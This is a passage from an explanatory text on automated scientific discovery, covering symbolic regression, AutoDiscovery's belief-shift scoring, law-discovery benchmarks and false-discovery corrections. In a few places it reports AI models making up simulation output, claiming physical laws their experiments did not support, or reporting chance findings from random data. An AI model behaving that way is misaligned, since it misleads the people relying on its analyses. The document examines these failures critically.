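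In *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (2013), MIC's developers agreed that it had less power but said they had designed it for a different job. Distance correlation tests whether any relationship exists, while MIC is supposed to give similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different shapes, so that a user can pick out the strongest. Even that is disputed. According to *Detecting Trivariate Associations in High-Dimensional Datasets*, Kinney and Atwal gave a mathematical argument for using plain mutual information instead.

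*An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015) reports that MIC's power improves substantially with the best settings, though a user who doesn't know the shape of a relationship may not find them. *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (2015) introduces a related statistic that adds up the scores from many grids instead of keeping the highest, and which seems to be about as powerful as distance correlation. Using either this statistic or distance correlation to detect relationships, and MIC only to rank the ones detected, would be sensible.

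### Evolving an equation

Symbolic regression searches for the equation that relates the variables, which a high MIC doesn't provide. The program has to find both the form of the equation and its parameters, whereas in ordinary regression a person chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the program finds only the parameters.

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a well-known method for finding equations that fit data, which they later released as a program called Eureqa. It starts with random equations made of variables, numbers and operations such as + and ×. It measures how well each one fits the data, discards the worst, and makes new equations by altering the remaining ones or swapping parts between them. For example, it might change a × a into a × √a. After many rounds, it lists the most accurate equation found at each length, and the user looks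 for the point where longer equations stop fitting much better.

Communications of the ACM's *Deep Data Dives Discover Natural Laws* reports that the method derived conservation laws from measurements of swinging pendulums, with no physics built in. The hard part was avoiding equations that are true but useless, such as sin²x + cos²x = 1, which holds whatever the pendulum does. Schmidt and Lipson excluded these by favouring equations that correctly predicted how fast one variable changes relative to another.

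Even a short equation that predicts well may be hard to interpret. The program found two simple equations in measurements of metabolism that accurately predicted new data, but neither Lipson nor the biologist who supplied the measurements had any idea what the equations meant.

### Three planets and three equations

Suppose the program has data on only three planets. Their distances from the sun, a, are in multiples of Earth's distance, and their orbital periods, T, are in years. Earth is at (1, 1), Mars at (1.524, 1.881) and Jupiter at (5.203, 11.862). Here are three equations it might consider:

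| Equation | Symbols | Average error on the three planets | Prediction for Neptune, at distance 30.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 25% | 30 years |
| T = a^1.5 | 3 | 0.024% | 165 years |
| T = 0.2455a² + 1.0618a − 0.3072 | 11 | 0% | 254 years |

The symbols are those to the right of the equals sign, including the operations. The quadratic in the last row fits best because an equation with three adjustable numbers can pass through any three points at different distances. But the middle equation, Kepler's law T² = a³ in another form, correctly predicts Neptune's true period of about 165 years, despite fitting the three planets slightly worse.

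A program can find the law by penalising complexity:

score = E + λC

E is the average error in per cent, C is the number of symbols, and λ is the amount of extra error the user would accept to save one symbol. The equation with the lowest score wins. If λ is 0.01, the quadratic scores 0 + 0.11 = 0.11 and the law scores 0.024 + 0.03 = 0.054. Among these three equations, the law wins for any λ between about 0.003 and 12.5. Below that range the quadratic wins, and above it T = a wins. Planetary data are unusually clean. With noisier data the range can be much narrower, and the choice of λ may then determine which equation wins.

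The penalty can also remove real effects. Kepler's law gives Jupiter a period of 11.868 years instead of 11.862, and nearly all of the difference comes from Jupiter's own mass, which is about a thousandth of the sun's. Newton's version of the law includes the planet's mass. A program that penalized long equations and had only these three points would treat the difference as noise.

A good fit is evidence that an equation predicts well within the range of the data. For the dwarf planet Ceres, at distance 2.767, the quadratic gives a period of 4.51 years, close to the true value of 4.60. Holding back Ceres as a test would therefore have made the quadratic look accurate. Holding back the most distant planet would be a much better test of whether the equation works outside the range.

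Other equations can fit the same data equally well. For any number c, adding c(a − 1)(a − 1.524)(a − 5.203) to the quadratic gives an equation that still fits exactly, because the extra term is zero at all three planets. If c is 0.01, the prediction for Neptune rises to 460 years.

The fit also doesn't establish a cause. Kepler's third law predicts a planet's distance from its period as well as its period from its distance, and it doesn't include gravity, which keeps the planets in orbit.

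### Building a model from parts

Many datasets don't fit a short equation. Monthly sales, for example, might combine steady growth, a yearly cycle and noise. The Automatic Statistician, which James Lloyd, David Duvenaud and colleagues described in 2014, builds a model from such parts and explains it in English.

The program builds models from basic patterns such as a straight line, a smooth curve, a repeating cycle and random noise. It fits each pattern alone and keeps the best. It then tries adding another pattern to the model, multiplying the model by another pattern, or switching from one pattern to another at a particular date. It keeps extending the model until no change improves the score. The score includes a penalty that increases with the number of adjustable settings in the model and with the logarithm of the number of data points.

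Each part has a stock phrase, and multiplying two parts changes the wording. For example, the program describes a cycle multiplied by a rising line as a cycle whose swings grow steadily. Given a record of the sun's brightness since 1610, it described a cycle of about 10.8 years that stopped in 1643 and resumed in 1716. Astronomers call this gap the Maunder minimum, a period with very few sunspots.

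The text comes directly from the model, so it can't depart from the calculation as a language model's summary can, but it can still mislead. The program can describe only the patterns on its list, and because it extends one model step by step, it may miss a better combination. The wording would also be the same whether a switch in 1643 came from a change in the sun or a change in how people measured it.

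### Extracting rules from a predictor

The sleep study's model contains 600 decision trees, which nobody can read as a hypothesis. The Discovery Engine, a program from the London company Leap Laboratories, fits a predictor of this sort and then extracts rules. According to *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025), the program cleans the data, tries several types of model and selects the best performer. It then looks for combinations of conditions under which the outcome is unusually high, low or variable. It labels a rule a "discovery" if the available data support it and a "hypothesis" if the model has extrapolated beyond them. A language model then compares the rules with published research.

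One rule concerned two enzymes that doctors measure in blood tests, AST and ALP. People with an ALP level of 50–66 had a lower risk of hepatitis C, but if their AST was also in the top fifth of the sample, their risk was much higher. This kind of result is useful because a method that examines one feature at a time would miss it.

The p-value attached to such a rule is less useful. It comes from comparing the people who meet both conditions with the whole sample. High AST is a known sign of hepatitis C, so this comparison could give a tiny p-value even if ALP made no difference. Comparing the people who meet both conditions with everyone who has high AST would test whether ALP adds anything.

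There are also many possible rules. Suppose a table has ten features, and a condition can start and end at any tenth of a feature's distribution. That gives 54 possible ranges for each feature and 45 × 54 × 54, or about 131,000, rules that combine two features. If none of them were real, about 6,600 would still pass the 0.05 threshold on average. A rule found this way needs to be tested on data the search did not use, even if the program already reports it as a discovery.

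Foxabbott and colleagues, who work for Leap, compared the program with the models in five published studies and report that it did at least as well on average in each. For the strength of concrete, they report that it cut the typical error from 3.26 megapascals to 0.28. That seems too low, because two samples from the same batch of concrete probably differ by more than 0.28. Test data could have leaked into the training data, or the units could be wrong. The program rescales data automatically, and an error of 0.28 standard deviations would be unremarkable.

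The concrete example also shows a problem with reading rules as facts about the world. The original model relied most on the concrete's age and water-to-cement ratio, while the Discovery Engine's model relied most on the aggregate-to-cement ratio. These results describe what each model used, and another model that predicts equally well could rely on different variables.

### Using theory to reject equations

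Known science can rule out an equation that fits the data, without any extra measurements. For example, the quadratic for the planets gives a negative period at any distance below about 0.27, so it can't be a law of orbits.

In *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of check. AI-Descartes first uses symbolic regression to produce several equations that fit the data. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows logically from given statements, then tests whether each equation follows from a set of axioms. For Kepler's law, the axioms included Newton's formula for gravity, the force needed to keep a planet in orbit, and the requirement that the two balance. If no equation follows exactly, the system measures how far each one is from the formula that does.

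None of the equations the system found for orbits followed exactly from the axioms, partly because their constants came from measurements. But the check separated good approximations from bad ones. For the solar system, one candidate had the period proportional to a^1.5 and was never more than 0.52% away from the theory. For pairs of stars, one candidate added together terms such as 1/(d²m₁²) and −m₁³m₂², where d is the distance between the stars and m₁ and m₂ are their masses. It fitted every measurement to within 0.15% but failed the system's checks on how the period should depend on the distance and on both masses.

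The check is only as reliable as the background theory, which IBM Research's *AI-Descartes* acknowledges may be incomplete or wrong, as Newton's laws are at very high speeds. Cornelio and colleagues gave the system measurements of how motion slows a clock, with Newtonian and relativistic axioms in turn, and could tell that the relativistic axioms explained the data better. A user who supplied only the Newtonian axioms would have rejected the correct formula. Kepler's law would also have failed the check when he published it, because Newton's theory came decades later.

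A less strict approach is to make theory part of the score. *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert* scores each equation by adding up its misfit with the data, its distance from the theory and the size of its coefficients. The user sets the weights, so an equation that contradicts a doubtful theory can still score best if the data support it strongly enough.

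Language models are trained on a lot of theory, but they don't apply it reliably. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave 14 models real data from 118 research problems and scored their equations for fit and for consistency with known science. The better-fitting of two models' equations for the same problem was also the more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of comparisons (counting ties in validity as half), close to the 50% expected by chance. One model's best-fitting equation in nuclear physics, for example, had a peak that doesn't exist.

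### Discovering a law or remembering it

If a language model sees the three planets and answers T² = a³, it may have worked out the law from the data or recognised the planets. Huang and colleagues gave 14 models only a description of the variables and asked for the published equation. All 14 models produced the right one for 11 of the 118 problems, and none did for 46. A user can run the same test. If the model gives the equation before seeing any data, giving it again afterwards is weak evidence that the model can discover equations from data.

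Researchers have tried to stop models from recalling famous equations by rewriting them in unfamiliar forms. *LLM-SRBench*, which combines rewritten equations with invented ones, reports that the best system recovered only 31.5% of them. Because a model may still recognise a rewritten law, *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the laws themselves. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. The model chooses the masses and distances, receives the resulting force, and has to work out the equation. The benchmark has 108 altered laws, each in three settings of increasing complexity.

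GPT-5 recovered the correct form of the law in 75.9% of tasks, but in only 40.3% of tasks with the hardest laws in the most complex setting. The measurements in these tasks had no noise. Adding even a tiny amount cut the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, by 12–16%. Letting models run code helped the weak ones but slightly hurt the strong ones, perhaps because they used it to refine an equation that was already wrong.

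The newest NewtonBench scores, from November 2026, are in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Three smaller models recovered between 37.7% and 66.5% of the laws when they worked in a simple loop. When each model kept a record of its hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each one, and reviewed it before answering, the scores rose to between 53.0% and 72.1%. The best score on the hardest tasks was still only 17.6%. We can't tell from these results how well the strongest current models would do.

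Huang and colleagues tested some stronger models on altered laws, adding new terms to published equations and letting the models query a simulator with realistic noise. GPT-6 did best, recovering the complete law in 42% of problems. On average, the models recovered the published part 92% of the time for equations they all knew and 61% of the time for equations none of them knew. They recovered the complete law 12–13% of the time in both cases. Memory apparently helped with the published part but hardly at all with the added terms. On a law of light absorption, all 14 models found the published form but none found the addition.

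A benchmark that measures only prediction would not show how often a model recovers the correct law. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) changed how GPT-4.1, an older model, chose its measurements and wrote its final answer on NewtonBench. The average prediction error fell from 0.626 to 0.149, but the share of laws the model recovered rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%. The error score can also hide missing predictions, because the calculation skips test points where an equation gives no answer. One equation from a smaller model gave an answer at only 770 of 4,259 test points and still received an ordinary score.

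*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles and forces that change over time. To pass, a model had to make accurate predictions and give a correct explanation in words. Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds within five attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed 36%, although GPT-5.5's predictions were more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without revising the underlying idea. The evidence is thin, because the two models' average explanation scores were 0.61 and 0.59, and that difference is well within the margin of error.

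In all these tests, researchers tell the model that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated room with balls, boxes and one altered physical law, and told them only to explore. GPT-6-Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs. The other 11 never did. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for a law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

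The models also explored a room with ordinary physics. In 13 of 36 reports from that room, they claimed an altered law or gave an explanation that their experiments didn't support. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, found that a ball travelled farther on a grey tile after an equal push, and reported that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

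## Letting software choose which hypotheses to test

In many tests of discovery programs, a person supplies the question. *DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents 264 tasks based on published papers, each with a dataset and a goal. The best system scored 25%, but the models tested are now long out of date. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), doesn't need a goal. The user uploads a table of data and sets the number of hypotheses to test, and the program chooses them. Ai2 put a version online in February 2026, and researchers had generated over 46,000 hypotheses with it by the end of May, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

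A program like this needs a way to decide which hypotheses are worth testing. AutoDiscovery favours those whose results change a language model's answers the most.

### One round of the search

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a loop in which copies of a language model take different roles:

1. A planner proposes an experiment, which here means an analysis of the data in the table.
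2. Another copy states a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.
3. A programmer writes Python code for the analysis and gets up to six attempts to make it run.
4. An analyst summarises the output, and a reviewer checks that the analysis followed the plan. The reviewer can send it back once.
5. The program asks the model repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the result, and then asks again with the result.
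6. It scores the change in the answers and uses the scores to decide which hypothesis to build on next.

The planner's instructions encourage it to combine columns into new variables, fit complex models and look at subsets of the data. This lets it find relationships that a simple screen would miss, but also makes chance findings more likely.

### Scoring a change of belief

Suppose the hypothesis is "Left-handed people report more trouble sleeping". The program prompts the model ten times to judge whether this is true. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, and two of the ten are yes. The program then runs the code, adds the result to the prompt and repeats the question ten times, and nine of the new answers are yes.

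AutoDiscovery turns these counts into Beta distributions. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, in this case the probability θ that the data support the hypothesis. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. If the program asks n times in each round and gets k₁ yeses before the result and k₂ after it, the two distributions are

before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

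after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

The extra 1s represent having no opinion before the first answer. In the example, the belief moves from Beta(3, 9), with an average of 0.25, to Beta(12, 10), with an average of 0.55. The second distribution is based on all 20 answers, including the earlier ones.

The original version of AutoDiscovery counts a result as surprising only if the average moves across 0.5. It measures the size of the surprise by how far the second distribution is from the first:

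surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln(after(θ)/before(θ)) dθ

This measure is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if the new one puts a lot of probability where the old one had little. The example scores about 2.4 nats, the unit when the measure uses natural logarithms.

The threshold can exclude a large change in the model's answers and count a small one. If only seven of the later answers had been yes, the average would have been 0.45 and the result wouldn't have counted, even though the model had gone from mostly no to mostly yes. A change from five yeses to six does count, because the average starts at exactly 0.5.

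### More answers are not more evidence

If the program asks 100 times in each round instead of ten, and gets 20 yeses before the result and 90 after it, the belief moves from Beta(21, 81) to Beta(111, 91). The score is then about 26 nats, roughly ten times as large, even though the survey data are the same.

All the answers come from one model looking at one result, so they measure how confident the model is, but the formula treats each answer as a separate observation. Asking the same doctor for a diagnosis 100 times would show whether the doctor was wavering, but it wouldn't reveal anything more about the patient. The original experiments used 30 answers from GPT-4o and eight from o4-mini, so the sizes of the two models' surprises aren't comparable.

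Agarwal and colleagues changed the scoring in February 2026. The model now chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model limited to yes or no may answer yes nearly every time to a claim it rates as fairly likely. The score is based on the change in the average, which for the example would be 0.30 with ten questions and 0.34 with 100. The program also adjusts for the largest change its settings allow.

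The method still gives the model's earlier belief a lot of weight. In one check, GPT-4o's belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan averaged 0.96. After the researchers showed it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, and the formula combined the two into 0.74, about the midpoint. Agarwal and colleagues consider this an improvement because the model's new answers did not reflect its earlier belief. But the formula would give a survey of 50 people the same weight as one of 50,000, unless the model's answers allowed for the difference. Users can now change the weight by hand.

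*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether three models gave consistent probabilities for related events, such as an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 1. When the researchers asked about each event in a separate chat, most sets of answers broke the rules of probability. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4's in one case out of 30. AutoDiscovery collects beliefs one hypothesis at a time, so they could contradict one another in the same way.

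The researchers also tested how well models update probabilities as evidence comes in. Each model had to identify an invented protein from a series of measurements, given the exact probability of each measurement for each protein. Models that answered immediately did badly, while reasoning models came very close to the correct probabilities. A harder version required a simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output until the researchers let it run code, after which it did about as well as the exact method. So models can update correctly when they are given the probability of each result under each hypothesis. With a real dataset they have to estimate those probabilities, and a bad estimate would make an ordinary result look surprising.

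### Deciding where to look next

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. If it builds on "Left-handed people report more trouble sleeping" with a hypothesis about left-handed shift workers, the new hypothesis becomes a branch of the old one. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, to choose which branch to extend. Each branch gets a score:

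score = s/N + C × √(2 ln M / N)

Here s is the number of surprises in the branch, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and M is the number of visits to its parent. The first term rewards branches that have produced surprises, and the second rewards branches the search has barely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them.

Suppose a parent has 16 visits. Its first branch has produced six surprises in 12 visits, and its second has produced one surprise in three visits. If C is 1, the first branch scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18 and the second scores 0.33 + 1.36 = 1.69, so the program visits the second. If C were zero, it would return to the first, and it might never revisit a good branch whose early visits happened to produce few surprises.

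In the original version, a hypothesis could gain more branches only as its visits increased, which produced wide, shallow trees of fairly simple hypotheses. The February update therefore compares each hypothesis with its branches and moves down whenever a branch scores higher. This produces deeper trees and more complex hypotheses. A long chain of refinements can be informative, but it can also end in a claim about a very small group of people.

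### Results on 21 datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance. With GPT-4o, tree search found 5–29% more surprising results than other methods, such as generating each hypothesis independently or always following the best branch. It came first on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, tree search did no better than always following the best branch, perhaps because o4-mini proposed fewer duplicates. The choice of search method may matter less with current models.

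These counts show that the program is good at finding what surprises its own model. To see whether people would be surprised too, the researchers collected 1,620 hypotheses from searches on four datasets and had three people rate each one. People were surprised by 67% of the results AutoDiscovery flagged as surprising. When the search instead asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11%.

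The paper overstates these people's expertise by calling them domain experts. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site for paid surveys, and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad technical field. Participants typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The rate was 62% among those who knew the subject well, 66% among those with medium familiarity and 64% among the rest. The overall figure of 67% must have a different basis, because an ordinary average of these groups can't exceed 66%. Participants rated the hypotheses from all the searches about equally interesting and useful, so searching for surprise didn't produce more useful ideas.

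Two annotators from the research team then checked 175 experiments on one dataset. They judged that 98.6% of the experiments were valid and that 98.0% of the code followed the plan. These results are reassuring about the programming, but they would be more convincing with outside checkers and more datasets.

None of these tests measured whether the findings hold in other data. Correct code can produce a fluke, and flukes are often surprising, so false findings are probably more common among the surprising results than among the results overall.

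In one of Ai2's own examples, which used data on breast cancer, AutoDiscovery found that patients with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in another gene, TP53, than chance would predict. The model's belief in this pattern rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Ai2 suggests that the two mutations may do the same job, or that cells with both may die. But the pattern could also appear if each mutation were common in a different type of breast tumour. A belief of 0.82 doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because all of them predict the same pattern.

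Ai2 also reports that several of the program's social science findings appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after researchers independently verified them. That is better evidence than a high score, but to judge the program's reliability we'd also need to know how many findings the researchers checked and rejected.

### Surprises that repeat earlier ones

The original AutoDiscovery compares each result with the model's expectations from before the search began. If the program finds that older people sleep worse, it can therefore count a later finding that retired people sleep worse as a second surprise, even though the first finding makes the second largely predictable.

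Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They ran searches of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, and showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief about each hypothesis. The average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but some new ones appeared where the earlier findings had led the model to expect the wrong result.

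Experts found the same problem, though less often. They said earlier findings would have been informative about 13 of 44 surprising results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Changing only the score to allow for earlier findings made almost no difference to what the program found. The researchers then made it skip hypotheses that earlier findings already gave evidence about, prefer ones unlike those it had tested, and discard duplicates. By the stricter count, the revised search found 31% more surprises, or about 41 more in 500 tests. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this search may avoid retesting an earlier finding. A user would want that retest if the earlier finding was a fluke.

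### A class tries the program

In spring 2026, students at the University of Washington used AutoDiscovery on materials science problems. Twenty-five teams proposed projects. Instructors and Ai2 researchers chose ten, which ran for several weeks, and Ai2 describes four of them.

The hypothesis that diagnostic tests wear batteries out came from one of these groups. But batteries that stay in a study longer could accumulate more tests and more wear, which would produce the same correlation. To find out, researchers could test half of a set of identical batteries often and the other half rarely, then compare the wear.

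Another group had data from six million simulations of polymers, which are long chain-like molecules. Chemists have long thought that two standard ways to estimate an atom's charge disagree most for atoms that attract electrons strongly, such as oxygen. AutoDiscovery found an apparent exception. The students traced the rule to its original paper and found no published explanation for the exception, so it is at least worth investigating.

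A third group was inserting light-sensitive segments into proteins. The program generated the hypothesis that successful insertions were attached at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. This agreed with every design the group had tested in the laboratory and with a long-established principle of protein binding. The hypothesis is therefore quite likely to be right, but it is not very new.

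The program generated no hypotheses worth pursuing from 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor, and about half of those it generated were illogical. It produced about 15 possible leads from real reactor measurements. The students blamed the simulated data, because the model's predictions are based on the real world. That can't be the whole explanation, since the polymer data were simulated too. Perhaps the polymer simulations followed real chemistry closely, while the reactor configurations included combinations that no engineer would build. An artifact of how someone generated the data can get the same surprise score as a discovery.

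### Data with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the true relationships in a real dataset, so it is hard to tell how many a program missed. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) addresses this problem with OpenHypBench, a set of 15 artificial datasets containing 351 planted relationships. Each dataset takes its variables from a real one, such as NHANES, and has 53–65 variables and between one million and ten million rows. Some variables are decoys, which correlate with a real cause but have no effect.

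A program sees only the table and the name of the outcome. To check a claim, the evaluator changes the relevant variable in the simulated world and measures the change in the outcome. Suppose a program claims that customers are six percentage points more likely to leave a shop once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. The evaluator sets the time since last purchase below and above 47 days for simulated customers and compares how many leave. The claim must have the right direction and conditions, and its effect size must be within 10% of the true value.

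All the methods in the table used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The F1 score combines the two percentages and is low if either is low.

| Method | Claims that were correct | Planted relationships found | F1 | Minutes per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that cannot run code | 18% | 33% | 0.24 | 12 |
| AutoDiscovery | 21% | 38% | 0.27 | 41 |
| Claude Code | 31% | 39% | 0.35 | 55 |
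| HypAgent | 47% | 51% | 0.49 | 45 |

AutoDiscovery did only slightly better than a model that saw summaries and 1,000 rows but couldn't run any analysis. One likely reason is that it searches for surprising results, and many true relationships are unsurprising. The test is also strict for a program that mainly reports associations, because a correct association can still fail as a causal claim.

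HypAgent, which the same researchers developed, did best. After accepting a hypothesis, it subtracts the part of the outcome that the hypothesis explains and searches what is left, so it doesn't keep finding the same strongest relationship. Before accepting a hypothesis, it also looks for conditions that change the effect and for confounders, third factors that influence two others and make them appear causally linked. Without this refinement step, its F1 score fell from 0.49 to 0.15.

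HypAgent still missed 172 of the planted relationships. In 53 cases it never identified the relevant variable. In the other 119 it identified the variable but got the form of the relationship or the size of the effect wrong. A variable the program identifies may well deserve attention, then, even when the program describes the effect incorrectly.

The benchmark may be somewhat easy for language models, since another Claude model proposed the planted relationships. That could help explain how a model without code found a third of them. Real relationships may not be ones a language model would think of.

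### Keeping claims within the evidence

The other problem is that a program can find a real pattern and then claim too much about it. StatefulDiscovery, a system described in *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026), tries to prevent this by keeping a written record of evidence and uncertainties. For each pattern, it lists a main hypothesis, alternative explanations, and ways the result could be an artefact. It runs analyses to distinguish between them and marks each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive. It then chooses whether to continue with that pattern or move to another.

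In one example, people with dyslexia seemed to lose more accuracy than others when they read faster. The effect was statistically significant, and differences between the pages they read didn't explain it. But when the system repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the result was inconclusive, so the system made only a cautious claim.

Chen and colleagues compared systems on 40 datasets and allowed each system 40 runs of code per dataset. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every claim from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and on how much it added to a basic analysis. The table includes SAGA, a system that revises its own goals as it searches.

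| System | Claims | Average support | Average value | Claims scoring at least 4 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 381 | 4.22 | 2.47 | 12.3% |
| AutoDiscovery | 387 | 3.70 | 2.59 | 9.3% |
| SAGA | 250 | 3.80 | 2.66 | 20.8% |
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 3.76 | 3.09 | 24.5% |

StatefulDiscovery had the largest share of claims that were both well supported and valuable, although its lead over SAGA was within the margin of error. AutoDiscovery may have been at a disadvantage because a tree search can't learn much from the 40 runs it was given here, whereas its developers gave it 500 hypotheses per dataset.

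On average, StatefulDiscovery's claims were less well supported than those of the plain agent, which had no special protection against overinterpretation. The plain agent mostly made simpler claims, which are easier to support. StatefulDiscovery's written record did help, since support fell from 3.76 to 3.11 when the researchers removed it, but it only partly made up for the system's more ambitious claims. A user who cares most about accuracy might prefer the plain agent, even though its claims are less interesting.

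The scores are approximate. Two researchers with relevant training rated 120 claims for support, and the automatic judge's score was within one point of their average 86% of the time. A one-point difference can move a claim across the cutoff of 4. The judge had only the evidence attached to each claim, so it could detect a conclusion that went beyond the reported analysis but could not check against other data whether the pattern was real.

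## Counting the false findings a search produces

A claim can match its analysis and still describe a fluke. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, tested this on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He generated random data for 100 people, covering five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, and asked the agent whether there were any interesting patterns. It reported that people with more education take part in fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, since the agent had compared a lot of things. The agent counted about 25 tests, adjusted the p-value to 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

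A result like this is ordinary. By the same calculation as for the 20 herbal tea trials, 25 independent tests of noise have a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, of giving at least one p-value below 0.05. The chance that at least one is as low as 0.019 is about 38%. The agent's adjusted figure, 25 × 0.019, is higher because multiplying gives an upper limit that holds even if the tests are related.

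Kucharski then started a fresh session with the same data. The agent reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001, and that the link between screen time and walking reverses with age. It offered an explanation for each finding, such as that older people who use screens more may be more active in general. Adjusting for 25 tests wouldn't remove the difference between men and women, because 25 × 0.0001 is only 0.0025. But in the first session, the agent had reported a p-value of 0.019 as its strongest result after comparing all the groups, so it had either skipped this comparison or tested it very differently. Striking results are therefore worth rerunning, in addition to counting the tests.

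*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gave agents data with no real relationship and traced most of their false positives to two causes. Some agents tried several models and believed the most significant one. Others misunderstood what a p-value means, an error that counting the tests would not have prevented.

### How many findings are false

Even with an exact count of the tests, we can't calculate what share of the findings are false without knowing how many of the hypotheses are true. If 5% of the hypotheses are true in a search of 500, the number AutoDiscovery tested on each dataset, then 25 are true and 475 are false. Tests with 80% power would detect about 20 of the true ones, and about 24 of the false ones would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. About 54% of the 44 findings would then be false, even though every one has a p-value below 0.05.

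In general, if π is the share of hypotheses that are true and α is the threshold,

false share = α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + power × π)

| True hypotheses | Threshold | Power | True findings | False findings | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 80% | 20 | 24 | 54% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 80% | 4 | 25 | 86% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 20% | 5 | 24 | 83% |
| 5% | 0.001 | 31% | 8 | 0.5 | 6% |

The last row applies a stricter threshold to the top row's data, which removes nearly all the false findings but also 12 of the 20 true ones. Nobody knows π in advance, so a user can't certify a particular list with the formula, but can try several plausible values to see how many of the findings might be false.

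A search that favours surprising results, as AutoDiscovery's score does, is probably closer to the case where 1% of hypotheses are true and 25 of 29 findings would be false. If the model's predictions are at all informative, the hypotheses it rates as unlikely are true less often than the others, and the search draws its findings from that group. If the predictions are uninformative, favouring surprises does not raise the share of false findings, but it has no benefit either.

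A result can also be surprising because an expected effect fails to appear, and then the danger is low power. If a model expects 100 hypotheses to be true and 90 of them are, tests with 80% power will miss 18 of the real effects and correctly find nothing for nine or ten of the ten false hypotheses. About two thirds of the surprising negative results will then be wrong. With 50% power, more than four fifths would be. Before concluding that an effect is absent, a user should check how small an effect the test could have detected.

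### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and a threshold of 0.05, a p-value has to be at or below 0.005. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own threshold, which here is its rank times 0.005. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

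| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Both corrections |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Both corrections |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | Only without correction |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | No |
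| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | No |

Six results pass without correction, two pass with Bonferroni and five pass with Benjamini–Hochberg. The two corrections give different counts because Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false finding to 5% or less, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate to 5% or less. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) defines that rate as the expected value of V/max(R, 1), where V is the number of false findings and R is the number of all findings, so a search that reports nothing counts as zero. The 5% is an average over many searches, so a single list of five findings could still include two or three false ones.

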